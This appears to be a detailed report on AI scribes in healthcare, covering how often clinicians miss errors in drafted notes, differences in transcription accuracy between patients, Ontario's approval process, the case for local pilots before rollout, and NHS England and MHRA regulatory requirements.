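Assuming one error per note makes review look more effective than it is, because a note with two errors is safe only if the clinician catches both. Suppose 10% of drafts contain two independent errors each, and clinicians catch 60% of errors. They would fully correct only 36% of the affected drafts (0.6 × 0.6), and 6.4% of signed notes would still contain an error, compared with 4% if each affected draft had one error. A clinician who finds one error may read the rest more carefully, which would put the share between 4% and 6.4%.

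An average catch rate can hide large differences between kinds of error. Suppose 6% of drafts have an omission, which clinicians catch 40% of the time, and another 4% have a wrong word, which they catch 90% of the time. Clinicians then catch 60% of errors overall, and 4% of drafts still have an error after review, but nine in ten of those remaining errors are omissions. If the supplier halves the number of wrong words, the share of drafts with an error falls from 10% to 8% before review, but only from 4% to 3.8% after review.

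A more accurate product can lead to worse records if clinicians review its drafts less carefully. For example, if the share of drafts with an error falls from 10% to 5%, but clinicians catch 60% of those errors instead of 90%, the share of signed notes with an error doubles from 1% to 2%.

### Why errors get past the reviewer

Some errors are strange enough that almost anyone would notice them. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into "plantenzorg" (plant care) and the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient "reports no fun". But after another patient talked about having had cancer, the same scribe wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which would look normal in many hospital notes. The cardiologists caught that error, though their examples can't show how many similar ones they missed.

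Reviewing a note also takes less thought than writing one. A clinician who writes a note has to remember the visit and decide what mattered, whereas a reviewer can just check whether the text looks right. Raka and colleagues argue that a fluent draft encourages this quicker kind of thinking. By the end of a clinic, the doctor may have seen three patients with similar knee pain and no longer remember which one mentioned a fall. The doctor can then end up relying on a plausible draft for that detail instead of checking the draft against memory.

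Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, makes errors in a draft harder to catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Checking a single dose takes similar extra effort when a clinician has to open a transcript and search it.

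Trust tends to grow when the first drafts are good. The same report says people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) warns that once notes seem "good enough", busy clinicians may review them less thoroughly. If a clinician sees 20 patients a day and one draft in 200 has a serious error, they will encounter one every two working weeks on average. People generally find it hard to keep looking carefully for something that rare.

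The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which people relied more on automation when they were short of time and another in which they relied less. It also describes a strict measure of automation bias, which counts the cases where someone first reaches the right answer and then changes it to match a wrong suggestion. This measure is difficult to apply to a scribe because the clinician usually sees the draft before writing anything. Even without automation bias, time pressure can let errors through because the clinician doesn't finish reading the draft.

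### Experiments on catching errors

The experiment closest to reviewing a scribe's draft is a small one by Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*. Three clinicians did 75 reviews of summaries that a language model had written from consultation transcripts and hospital records. They had to mark important source content missing from the summary, then edit the summary. The omissions were the model's own rather than planted. In the 38 reviews done without software help, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions.

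Those clinicians had advantages that a doctor in a busy clinic lacks. They knew they were looking for omissions, had the source, and spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each review. But they had never met the patients. Another language model had also determined which facts counted as omissions, so the clinicians may have left some unmarked because they considered them unimportant.

In a 2025 study separate from their test of two scribes, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians each received 18 messages with draft replies, and 4 of the replies contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed the errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected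 all four. Even so, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

In the study, according to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and the group sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Since they missed about two-thirds of the errors overall, they must often have edited a draft without correcting its error. A record of edits therefore doesn't prove that a clinician checked the facts.

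If 10% of scribes' drafts contained an error and clinicians caught only a third of those errors, 6.7% of signed notes would still contain one. Clinicians could catch more than a third because they were present at the consultation and can remember some of it, or fewer because a note is usually longer than a reply to a message and covers more facts. Four errors and 20 physicians from one hospital system are too few for a hospital to estimate reliably how many errors its own clinicians would catch.

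The study also gives only weak support to the common view that people find omissions harder to catch than wrong statements. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of each type of error, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to their audit. Clinicians may still find omissions harder to catch in scribes' notes, because they have only their memory to check the notes against.

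Radiologists did better in an experiment by Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*. Twelve radiologists in China proofread 100 reports containing 64 planted errors, such as "left" written for "right" or a missing word. They caught 65% on average, ranging from 36% for one resident to 94% for one senior radiologist. The slowest reader took a little over three minutes per report.

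These results probably overstate how well clinicians would check a scribe's note. The radiologists knew they were looking for errors, and the reports contained far more errors than ordinary ones do. Many errors also contradicted something else in the same report, such as a left finger in the findings and a right finger in the conclusion. A wrong dose in a scribe's note is often harder to notice because nothing else in the note contradicts it.

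In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, junior radiologists caught 80% of the naturally occurring errors and senior radiologists 78%. Physicians from other fields caught 66% and non-physicians 38%, which suggests that knowing the specialty helps. But people who can find errors in a test may still miss them at work. In *RadCLARE*, two radiologists checked 1,000 reports that colleagues had already finalised and found 506 errors.

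Zhou and colleagues studied notes dictated in real practice and found that physicians removed only about half of the clinically significant errors that transcriptionists had left in them.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a more encouraging result from a randomised trial. General cardiologists reported clinically significant invented content in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical language model. Cardiologists overseeing the model identified most of its inventions, and the combination produced fewer errors overall. This is good evidence that expert oversight can work, but the 6.5% excludes any inventions the cardiologists overlooked. Doctors also probably assess a second opinion on a complex case more attentively than they review their twentieth routine note of the day.

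### How much clinicians edit, and how long it takes

GPs who use scribes vary widely in how much they correct. In the survey reported in *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of the 141 users said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. While 41% corrected nearly all of it, 16% corrected 10% or less. Those who rarely make corrections may have a better product or simpler consultations, or they may be missing errors. About half of the users thought the errors were minor or insignificant, but they could only judge the ones they had noticed.

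Comparing drafts with signed notes would give better data than asking clinicians what they remember. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes such work on real notes as limited. The comparison would also need the recording, because the two versions alone don't reveal errors the clinician missed.

Careful review takes time that hospitals may have hoped to save. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, according to *For the record*. At that rate, editing drafts for 20 patients would take an hour and a half. Raka and colleagues cite a study of five US academic health centres in which clinicians who adopted scribes saved an average of 13 minutes in the record system per eight hours of scheduled time. If they spent one extra minute checking each note, they would lose that saving after 13 patients.

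In the same study, resident physicians saved the most time, 94 minutes per eight hours, but they may also be the least experienced reviewers. They have more documentation to do than other clinicians, which may explain much of the difference. Raka and colleagues found no study of whether trainees catch scribes' errors or sign accurate notes.

### Patients as a second check

Patients sometimes find errors in notes that clinicians have signed. In one English case, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of the nerve damage seen in multiple sclerosis. The AI scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had demyelination. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* attributes the case to a warning from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, which the Guardian had reported.

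The Next Web lists three more errors from the warning. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name. A second left out a consultant's instruction for the patient to request a repeat prescription of migraine medication. A third recorded advice to continue Prozac, an antidepressant that the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes another patient whose summary contained a wrong diagnosis. The patient, who worked in health care, recognised the error and eventually got it corrected, but called the experience "very traumatising". Healthwatch warns that an error like this may stay in the record if the patient doesn't notice it.

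These accounts show that clinicians do sign drafts containing serious errors, but not how often. Healthwatch collected 44 stories through a voluntary survey, and some were positive, including one from a patient who found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch also says it is unclear whether scribes lead to more or fewer errors than clinicians' own notes.

Healthwatch's opinion poll is more representative. YouGov surveyed 4,039 adults in April 2026, and 69% said they would feel more comfortable with scribes if professionals clearly committed to checking the text. Of the 2,795 who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were unaware of any scribe being used, in many cases probably because their clinician wasn't using one. But patients who don't know about a scribe have less reason to look for its errors, so Healthwatch recommends telling patients when they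 book and giving them a contact for reporting mistakes.

Patients can check some facts better than anyone else, such as whether they smoke or which knee hurts. Healthwatch also heard from people who worry that scribes will misunderstand their accent, their English or a speech difficulty. One patient with a communication disability found that AI-generated notes did not match what they had meant to say, and felt their GPs were unwilling to accommodate their needs. The people whose speech is hardest for the software to transcribe may therefore also have the most trouble getting a note corrected.

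Sorin and Klang warn in *AI Scribe Safety* (2026) that patients usually see the note after the clinician has signed it, when copies and summaries may already repeat its mistakes. Correcting the note won't necessarily correct a referral letter based on it.

### Aids to review

Four common safeguards address different kinds of error.

| Safeguard | Errors it could expose | Errors it would probably miss |
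|---|---|---|
| Compulsory attestation that the note is correct | Those a slower reading would reveal | Fluent errors the clinician no longer remembers well enough to question |
| Links from each statement to the audio | Inventions, wrong drugs and doses, lost negations | Omissions, because there is no statement to link |
| Highlighted doses and allergies | Wrong entries that the clinician recognises as wrong | Missing entries and errors elsewhere in the note |
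| Read-back to the patient | Wrong history, allergies, sides and plans | Technical findings and doses the patient doesn't know |

The case for attestation is the weakest. Attestation records who takes responsibility for the note, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, so attestation may make some clinicians more careful. But radiologists had approved the 1,000 reports in which *RadCLARE* found 506 errors. The wording of the requirement also varies. *Regulating the drafting fiction* quotes Australian guidance that clinicians must confirm the information is "true, accurate, and complete", while Manitoba's medical regulator tells them to "verify and validate" it. A box labelled "I have reviewed this note" doesn't specify what to check the note against, and ticking it is likely to become a habit after a few hundred notes.

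Links to the audio should help because they make checking easier, and in the experiment with 2,784 people, extra effort made corrections less likely. A doctor can click on "80 units" and hear "eight units" without searching a ten-minute recording, but may never click if they already trust the draft. A hospital should therefore ask the supplier how often clinicians open the links and whether doing so leads to more corrections. Links to the transcript are less useful because a misheard drug name will be wrong in both the transcript and the note.

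There is some direct experimental evidence on highlighting, but it comes from software that marks likely omissions and unsupported statements rather than doses and allergies. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, the share of omissions that either the clinician or the software pointed out rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with highlighting, and reviews took no longer. The share that clinicians pointed out themselves rose only to 60.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

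It is unclear whether the highlighting improved the summaries. In an automated check, editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without it, and clinicians edited unsupported sentences about as often whether or not the software had flagged them. The software highlighted an average of 15 sentences per consultation, nearly a third of the transcript. Marking only doses and allergies would produce fewer highlights, which would be easier to review. The screen should show an empty allergy field when an allergy is missing, so that clinicians don't have to notice the omission in the text of the note.

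A hospital could also have a second language model check the draft, but this works poorly for omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of such a checker on pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. The checkers scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered text, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission (guessing would give 50%).

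Two other methods first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. They detected 25% and 37% of the notes with an omission, with false alarms on 3% and 6% of complete notes. On real notes from the three commercial scribes, they detected 52% and 85%, but flagged 22% and 44% of the notes in which the audit found no errors. Some of those flags may have been right, since the audit probably missed some omissions. Either way, a clinician who gets warnings on a large share of notes that look normal may start to ignore them.

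In a read-back, the doctor reads the allergies, medicine changes and follow-up plan aloud from the draft before the patient leaves, while the patient's memory of the visit is fresh. The doctor might say, "So you're taking clobazam, ten milligrams at night, and you'll ring us the same day if you get a rash." If the draft says clonazepam, either of them may catch the error. Read-back takes perhaps half a minute and, unlike links, can expose an omission. It only works if the draft is ready before the patient leaves and the doctor reads from the screen instead of from memory. Some patients will also agree with whatever a doctor reads to them.

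A hospital can compare these safeguards by planting errors in draft notes. Raka and colleagues propose an exercise in which a trainee sees an actor playing a patient while a scribe runs, then corrects a note containing planted errors. The exercise would also suit experienced staff. To make the test realistic, most notes should have no planted error, and clinicians should see several other patients before they review the draft. The hospital can then count how many errors of each type clinicians catch in the groups with and without a safeguard, while keeping the altered notes out of real patients' records.

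## Whether a local pilot should come before rollout

A pilot is a limited trial in which a few clinicians use a system with real patients, and the hospital checks the results before deciding whether to extend it. The argument for running one before rollout has five premises:

1. Some errors in clinical notes can injure patients.
2. Clinicians miss some of those errors when they review drafts.
3. A product's accuracy elsewhere does not settle how accurate it will be in this hospital.
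4. A limited trial can reveal failures while they affect few patients.
5. The trial costs less than the harm it avoids.

There is already good evidence for the first two points. One wrong digit can kill a patient, and in the experiments most similar to note review, people missed between about a fifth and two-thirds of the errors. The other three points depend on the hospital and the product, and most objections to piloting concern them.

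### How accuracy differs between patients and settings

Some of the widest gaps in transcription accuracy between patients come from recordings of real home nursing visits in New York. In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) wrote reference transcripts of what ten patients said, five Black and five White, and compared them with the output of several speech recognisers.

| Recogniser | Median word error rate, White patients | Median word error rate, Black patients |
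|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general version | 33% | 50% |
| Amazon, medical version | 37% | 54% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 72% | 75% |

All of these rates are high, partly because the researchers counted leaving out an "um" or a repeated word as an error. Commercial human transcription services, which tend to leave such words out, had an error rate of 14%. But the researchers picked long recordings with little background noise, so ordinary visits might produce more errors.

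With five patients in each group, one or two unusual voices could account for much of the gap in error rates between Black and White patients. The gap may also not extend to dangerous errors. The patients mentioned only 21 medical names, such as Tylenol and Xanax, and the Amazon recognisers got these wrong more often for White patients than for Black patients. But the overall gap is probably real, because Zolnoori and colleagues also cite earlier research in which commercial recognisers made nearly twice as many errors for African American speakers.

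Short answers were a problem for everyone. Amazon's general version had an average error rate of 86% on utterances of fewer than five words and 37% on those of more than 11, mainly because the software attributed words to the wrong speaker when people talked fast or over each other. The review *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* reports that recognisers mishandled more than 94% of "yes/no" cues. Many important answers in a consultation are that short ("no", "the left one", "twice a day"). A doctor who asks many closed questions may therefore get worse notes than a colleague who uses the same product but lets patients talk.

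Illness can affect speech too. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* reports that accuracy falls substantially for people who stutter, people with dysarthria (slurred speech caused by poor muscle control) and people with neurodegenerative disease. The figures for memory problems are less clear. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites a study in which the ranges of word error rates overlapped, at 15% to 34% for older adults with normal cognition and 23% to 34% for those with memory complaints, mild impairment or dementia. A product could do badly in a hospital's stroke unit or memory clinic and still have a good average across the whole hospital.

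Accuracy also varies with accent and language. Zolnoori and colleagues cite Graham and Roll, who found that Whisper handled American and Canadian accents better than non-native ones, especially those of native speakers of tonal languages such as Vietnamese. *Domain-Aware Speaker Diarization On African-Accented English* (2025) tested eight programs that separate speakers. Their error rate was about 33% on clinical conversations, higher than on general speech, mainly because they more often detected speech where there was none. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which describes a phone-based clinical assistant, reports that general-purpose Arabic recognisers often got more than 30% of the words in drug names wrong. It also gives the example of a Spanish patient's "sí" ("yes") being transcribed as the letter C.

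Published evaluations of scribes rarely cover these patients. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, most have studied English speakers in straightforward consultations, but patients and relatives in Singapore, for example, routinely switch languages mid-conversation.

A test in one language would miss some errors that occur in consultations with an interpreter. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) wrote five Spanish-English scenes with 20 deliberate interpreter mistakes and played the recordings to two AI scribes in August 2025. One scribe's notes repeated 11 of the mistakes and the other's repeated 12. In one scene, the clinician asked about black stools (a possible sign of internal bleeding) or bright red blood. The interpreter asked only about the red blood, and the patient said no. Both scribes' notes said that the patient had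 no black stools.

A note can also mislead even when it accurately records what the doctor said. In another scene, the doctor recommended two extra-strength Tylenol every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both notes said six hours, so Rabotin and colleagues counted this as an interpreter error that the scribes had not carried into the notes. But the patient had heard an instruction that allows 6 grams of paracetamol a day, above the usual limit of 4 grams, and nobody could learn that from reading either note.

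A clinician who speaks no Spanish would have written down many of the same mistakes, so the study doesn't show that scribes make interpreted visits more dangerous. One scribe picked up a child's wheezing from the Spanish after the interpreter had left it out. The study also shows that two products with nearly equal error totals can fail on different sentences, and a hospital with many interpreted visits would want to know which sentences each product gets wrong.

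Figures for other settings are less complete. Background noise doubled the share of unsafe outputs in Jiang and colleagues' simulated consultations. There are hardly any figures on masks specifically, and the Veterans Health Administration's comparison had too few masked recordings to isolate their effect. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* describes studies in neurosurgery and radiology that consistently reported trouble with specialist vocabulary, noise and multiple speakers.

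A hospital's mix of patients can change its error rate even if the product works the same way everywhere. Suppose a scribe makes a clinically significant error in 4% of drafts from ordinary consultations and 12% of those from consultations with an interpreter. The overall rate would be 4.4% at a test site where 5% of consultations have an interpreter, and 7.2% at a hospital where 40% do.

A hospital could do this calculation without a pilot if the supplier published an error rate for each group of patients, but it would have to assume that its rooms, microphones and staff resemble those at the test site. The rates would also need to be recent. Most of the accent and illness figures above come from older recognisers, and in a newer product with fewer errors overall, the gap between groups may be narrower, wider or unchanged.

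### Ontario's approved scribes

Hospitals may hope to rely on a government's list of approved products instead of testing. Ontario's list took effect in April 2025 and contains 20 vendors, though doctors may also buy from others. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, compiled the list.

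Vendors first declared that their products met certain requirements. The agency then scored them out of 530 points and approved those with at least 371. The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 points, or 4% of the total, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159, or 30%. No criterion had a minimum score, so a vendor that scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls could still have been approved with up to 437 points.

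To judge accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. All 20 approved products made errors:

| Error | Products |
|---|---|
| Invented content, such as a referral for therapy or a finding of "no masses" | 9 of 20 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Missing key details about mental health in at least one of the two notes | 17 of 20 |
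| Missing some or all of those details in both notes | 6 of 20 |

Two recordings are far too few to estimate any product's error rate. The 20 results also aren't independent, because every product was tested on the same drug names and some may use the same recogniser. One difficult name could explain most of the 12 wrong drugs. But the test may also have made the products look better than they are. Vendors signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but they produced them out of the evaluators' sight and could have run each recording several times and sent the best result. The agency also asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias but didn't ask for test results, so it learned nothing about accents.

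The test was cheap, involved no patients and found errors in every product that made the list, but its results had almost no influence on approval. The Logic reported that Ontario had also been piloting several tools in about 150 family practices. A trial protects patients only if someone compares the notes with what people said and a bad enough result can block the purchase.

Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum scores in future AI purchases and to require results from bias tests, but it refused to give accuracy, security and bias more weight. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use scribes, write that physicians had been assured that the approved products met provincial requirements for clinical functions. They thought the worst finding was how much the agency relied on vendors' own claims.

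Several people objected that the audit tested old software. Henry Li, an emergency physician quoted in Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, dates the tests to 2024 and says models were much less accurate then. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a meeting at which the auditor spoke, says the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025. The tests were part of the selection, so they took place no later than April 2025, over a year before the audit came out in May 2026.

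Li is probably right that the same products would do better now. But the notes that Fox and colleagues collected, mostly in August 2026, still contained wrong drugs and invented findings. If a year is enough to make a bad result obsolete, the same is true of an approval. A hospital that buys from the list today has no test of the version it will get.

Another reply was that clinicians review every note. Will Falk, a consultant quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), said that every serious deployment assumes this. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician whom Glauser interviewed, always revises his AI scribe's drafts. He once corrected a draft that recorded a patient who had two drinks a week as abstaining from alcohol. Review catches some errors, but Haque can only report the ones he noticed. The reply would be stronger if Ontario had measured how many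 errors its doctors catch, but it had not required the software to ask them to confirm that they had read the note.

*Double Checking Doctor Notes*, a page by the malpractice firm Gluckstein Lawyers, reports that Ontario officials said they knew of no reports of patient harm among the roughly 5,000 physicians who use scribes. This is weak evidence of safety, because incident reports rarely trace a medication error back to a scribe, but it is some evidence against scribes causing frequent and obvious injuries.

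CJME reported that Stephen Crawford, the responsible minister, told reporters the errors had come up in testing, not in use with doctors. The auditor replied that her own doctor had used a scribe at a recent visit. The products tested come from the same vendors as those used in clinics, so the test errors are a reason to look for errors there too.

### Objections that change the design of a pilot

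**Volunteers are unrepresentative.** A pilot that takes the first clinicians to sign up will mostly get enthusiasts. When Canada offered funded scribe licences to primary care clinicians, more than 6,000 registered within two days, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. Enthusiasts may know the software well and correct it carefully, or they may trust it too much. Either way, the share of errors they catch is a poor guide to the share that colleagues will catch when they start using a scribe because the hospital tells them to.

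The patients in a pilot can be just as unrepresentative. Li doesn't ask patients in crisis for consent to use a scribe, and Bolu Ogunyemi, the president of the Canadian Medical Association, told Glauser that about one in 20 patients at his clinic opt out. If those who decline are more often anxious, unwell or unsure of their English, the pilot will test the scribe on the easiest conversations. A hospital can reduce both problems by enrolling whole clinics, including reluctant staff, and by recording which kinds of patients are missing. It should not pressure patients to take part. A participant at the C.D. Howe meeting described a physician who refused to see a patient because the patient didn't want a scribe.

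Small pilots miss rare harms, and no affordable pilot will show that a scribe never causes a death. But a pilot can count the errors that lead to harm, which are much more common than the harm itself, and it can include staged recordings to test for the most dangerous ones. The hospital then needs to keep checking after rollout, and shouldn't describe a pilot without injuries as proof of safety.

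Updates make a local pilot's results outdated, but they are a bigger problem for published studies and government approvals, which are usually older and which the hospital can't rerun. Rabotin and colleagues warn that scribes are updated often and without notice, which limits how far anyone can reproduce their findings. If the hospital keeps its test recordings, it can play them to each new version and compare the results. It should also require the supplier to give notice of updates. Otherwise, it could miss a fall in accuracy halfway through the pilot by averaging the results from before and after an update.

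**Staff may turn to unapproved tools.** Falk warned that strict policy could push clinicians back into "unmanaged grey usage" of consumer products. Unapproved tools can expose patient information. The Auditor General of Ontario reported that in September 2024, a transcription tool that a former employee had used without approval recorded patient information at a hospital meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Nobody at the C.D. Howe meeting could say how common unapproved use is.

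Faster approval might not stop staff from using unapproved tools. Ontario gave its civil servants an approved chatbot in May 2024, but unapproved sites made up 94% of their generative AI use between April and August 2025. Clinicians may behave differently, and a scribe that writes into the patient's record has advantages over a consumer tool. Still, a hospital can't assume that staff will drop their own tools once it offers one.

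Before the pilot begins, the hospital should find out which clinicians already use a scribe of their own, since nobody is checking those scribes. If there are many such clinicians, the safest plan may be to move them onto the pilot product first while everyone else waits. Publishing an end date for the pilot would give those who are waiting less reason to find their own scribe.

### Objections that could defeat the case

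Clinicians lose out when a pilot delays rollout. Glauser cites a US study of 263 physicians in which burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. In an independent evaluation of the Canadian licences, about 80% of clinicians reported a significant reduction in cognitive load. Roughly three-quarters reported saving time, and about a fifth of those used the time to see or take on more patients, so some patients lose out during a delay too. Crawford put the saving at five to seven hours a week, far more than the 16 minutes per eight hours of patient care in the US study that Glauser cites. Most of these figures come from clinicians' own reports, and people who wanted a scribe are likely to rate it well.

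A pilot of two or three months that starts in the most overloaded clinics would avoid part of the harm of delaying rollout, because the clinicians who most need relief would get it first. The case against a pilot is much stronger if the pilot has no end date, or if doctors are so short of time that notes go unwritten. Participants at the C.D. Howe meeting generally thought that investing too little in health care AI was riskier than adopting it more widely, but only if safeguards for accuracy, bias and security keep pace.

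A more serious objection is that existing notes also contain errors, as the interns' ward-round notes showed. They can also be unfair, and *Beyond Time Saved* cites research in which clinicians used stigmatising terms more often for patients from minority backgrounds. If a scribe would improve the record, each week of piloting delays better notes for patients.

As an invented example, suppose a hospital signs 1,000 notes a day and could pilot a scribe on 50 of them for 60 working days. If the scribe raises the share of signed notes with a clinically significant error by 2 percentage points over current practice, immediate rollout would add 19 faulty notes a day among the 950 outside the pilot. If it lowers the share by the same amount, running the pilot first would leave 19 avoidable faulty notes a day, or 1,140 in total.

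If the two possibilities are equally likely, and the hospital would spot a bad scribe within 60 days anyway, the pilot doesn't reduce the expected number of errors. But a hospital that isn't comparing notes with recordings may not spot it for much longer. If it takes 240 working days, about a year, immediate rollout adds 4,560 faulty notes. The pilot then comes out ahead as long as the scribe is more than a quarter as likely to be worse as it is to be better:

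chance it is worse × 240 days > chance it is better × 60 days

This assumes that the pilot detects the problem. It also counts all clinically significant errors equally, although a scribe could reduce their number but introduce a few that are more dangerous.

The best alternative to a pilot is to roll out at once and check a sample of notes from the first day. By the same calculation, this would add only 380 faulty notes if it exposed a bad scribe within 20 days. But checking each note takes the same effort in either case, so a team that can check 50 notes a day will probably need about as long to find a problem after a full rollout as in a pilot. In the meantime, the scribe will have written 20 times as many notes. Withdrawing a tool from a whole hospital is also harder than ending a trial. Immediate rollout with checks makes sense mainly when a hospital has good reason to expect an improvement,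 such as results for the same version from a similar hospital with similar patients, and evidence that its own notes are poor.

Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026), in *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, argue that the systems introduce significant risks and that patients should refuse them, an objection that also applies to pilots. A hospital can partly address this objection by starting with silent running, in which the scribe's output is not added to the record or used in care. That removes the clinical risk but not the privacy risk, because the software still records the consultation. If a product fails on test recordings, the critics are right about that product, and the hospital should reject it without exposing any patients.

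A pilot is also not worth running if its result can't affect the rollout. A hospital that has signed a five-year contract for every clinician, with no right to withdraw, will roll out the software regardless of what the pilot finds. It would do better to spend the money on checking signed notes.

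## What regulators require and who answers for an error

A pilot doesn't exempt a hospital or its supplier from the rules. NHS England allows a pilot of an ambient scribe only if it lasts no more than four months and nobody uses it to bypass compliance. The hospital therefore needs the same safety documents as a full rollout before it records the first consultation. It must also involve its integrated care board, the body that plans NHS services in its area. Four months is about 84 working days, so a pilot of 60 working days would leave about five weeks to fix a fault and test again.

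### What a hospital in England needs before first use

NHS England is now on version 3 of its guidance, which replaced version 2 in July 2026. Before first use, a hospital needs:

- a named clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician trained in managing the risks of health software
- its own safety file under a standard called DCB0160, containing a hazard log, a monitoring plan and a safety case (a reasoned argument that the remaining risks are acceptable)
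- the supplier's safety case report under DCB0129, the matching standard for manufacturers
- a data protection impact assessment, and the supplier's completed Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, the NHS's baseline check on digital products
- its own decision on whether the product is a medical device, which should not rest on the supplier's declaration
- a connection to the patient record system, trained users, and a rule that a clinician approves every output before anyone acts on it

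The hospital and the supplier each need a safety file because they know different things. The supplier may know how often its recogniser confuses similar drug names, but only the hospital knows that its epilepsy clinic prescribes clobazam every day. A hospital that copies the supplier's hazard log will miss the dangers that come from its own patients, rooms and staff.

The current legal duty is to "have regard to" the two standards, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, although NHS England's *Clinical risk management standards* describes compliance as mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. In practice, a hospital needs a good reason to depart from the standards, but doing so is not automatically unlawful. Since July 2025 the law has allowed standards of this kind to carry a duty to comply, and since February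 2026 that duty can extend to IT suppliers. The duty to comply will probably apply to DCB0129 and DCB0160 only once NHS England revises the two standards.

The current versions of the standards date from 2018, before ambient scribes used large language models. All 11 focus groups that NHS England held about them in 2025 identified important gaps, including AI governance. Participants also wanted stronger compliance tracking and clearer consequences for organisations that ignore the rules. Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS* reports a similar finding from England's safety investigator, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). After examining electronic prescribing, HSSIB concluded in May 2026 that national bodies did not adequately oversee compliance with digital safety standards. A hospital can therefore have a complete safety file that nobody outside the hospital has reviewed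 critically.

NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers in October 2026 and leaves all assurance to the local organisation. To join, a supplier submits evidence of benefit in the NHS, a video of the product's features and a description of how it monitors performance. Officials then make "preliminary completion checks" on the documents, according to NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*. Ontario, by contrast, tried each product on two recordings. A hospital can use the registry to collect documents and rule out suppliers that have none, but it still has to test the notes itself.

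### When a scribe counts as a medical device

In Great Britain, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. The instructions, labelling and marketing establish this intent. NHS England used to think that a scribe that summarised consultations with generative AI would probably qualify. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces the device rules, has since decided otherwise. The table covers seven of the nine examples in the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on July 29, 2026.

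| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud, for review | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary from the conversation and the record, for review | No |
| Summarises the consultation and offers "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Only summarises, but the manufacturer claims that it guides diagnosis and improves outcomes | Yes |
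| Saves notes without review, then decides on follow-up tests and orders them | Yes |

Whether a product counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose, not on how much harm its errors could do. A scribe that isn't a device doesn't become one by writing "clonazepam" for "clobazam", or even by inventing a diagnosis, because the MHRA does not treat unintended output as a new purpose in itself. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" has no effect if the sales material implies that the product is for diagnosis.

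The last row of the table combines two features, so it doesn't settle whether a product that saves notes without review but orders nothing is a medical device. The law firm Bristows argues in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)* that such a product probably would be, since software that works without a clinician's check is hard to describe as administrative help. A hospital should therefore get legal advice before switching off the approval step to save time. It should also recheck the product's status after each update, because a supplier can add an "insights" button after the hospital has bought the product.

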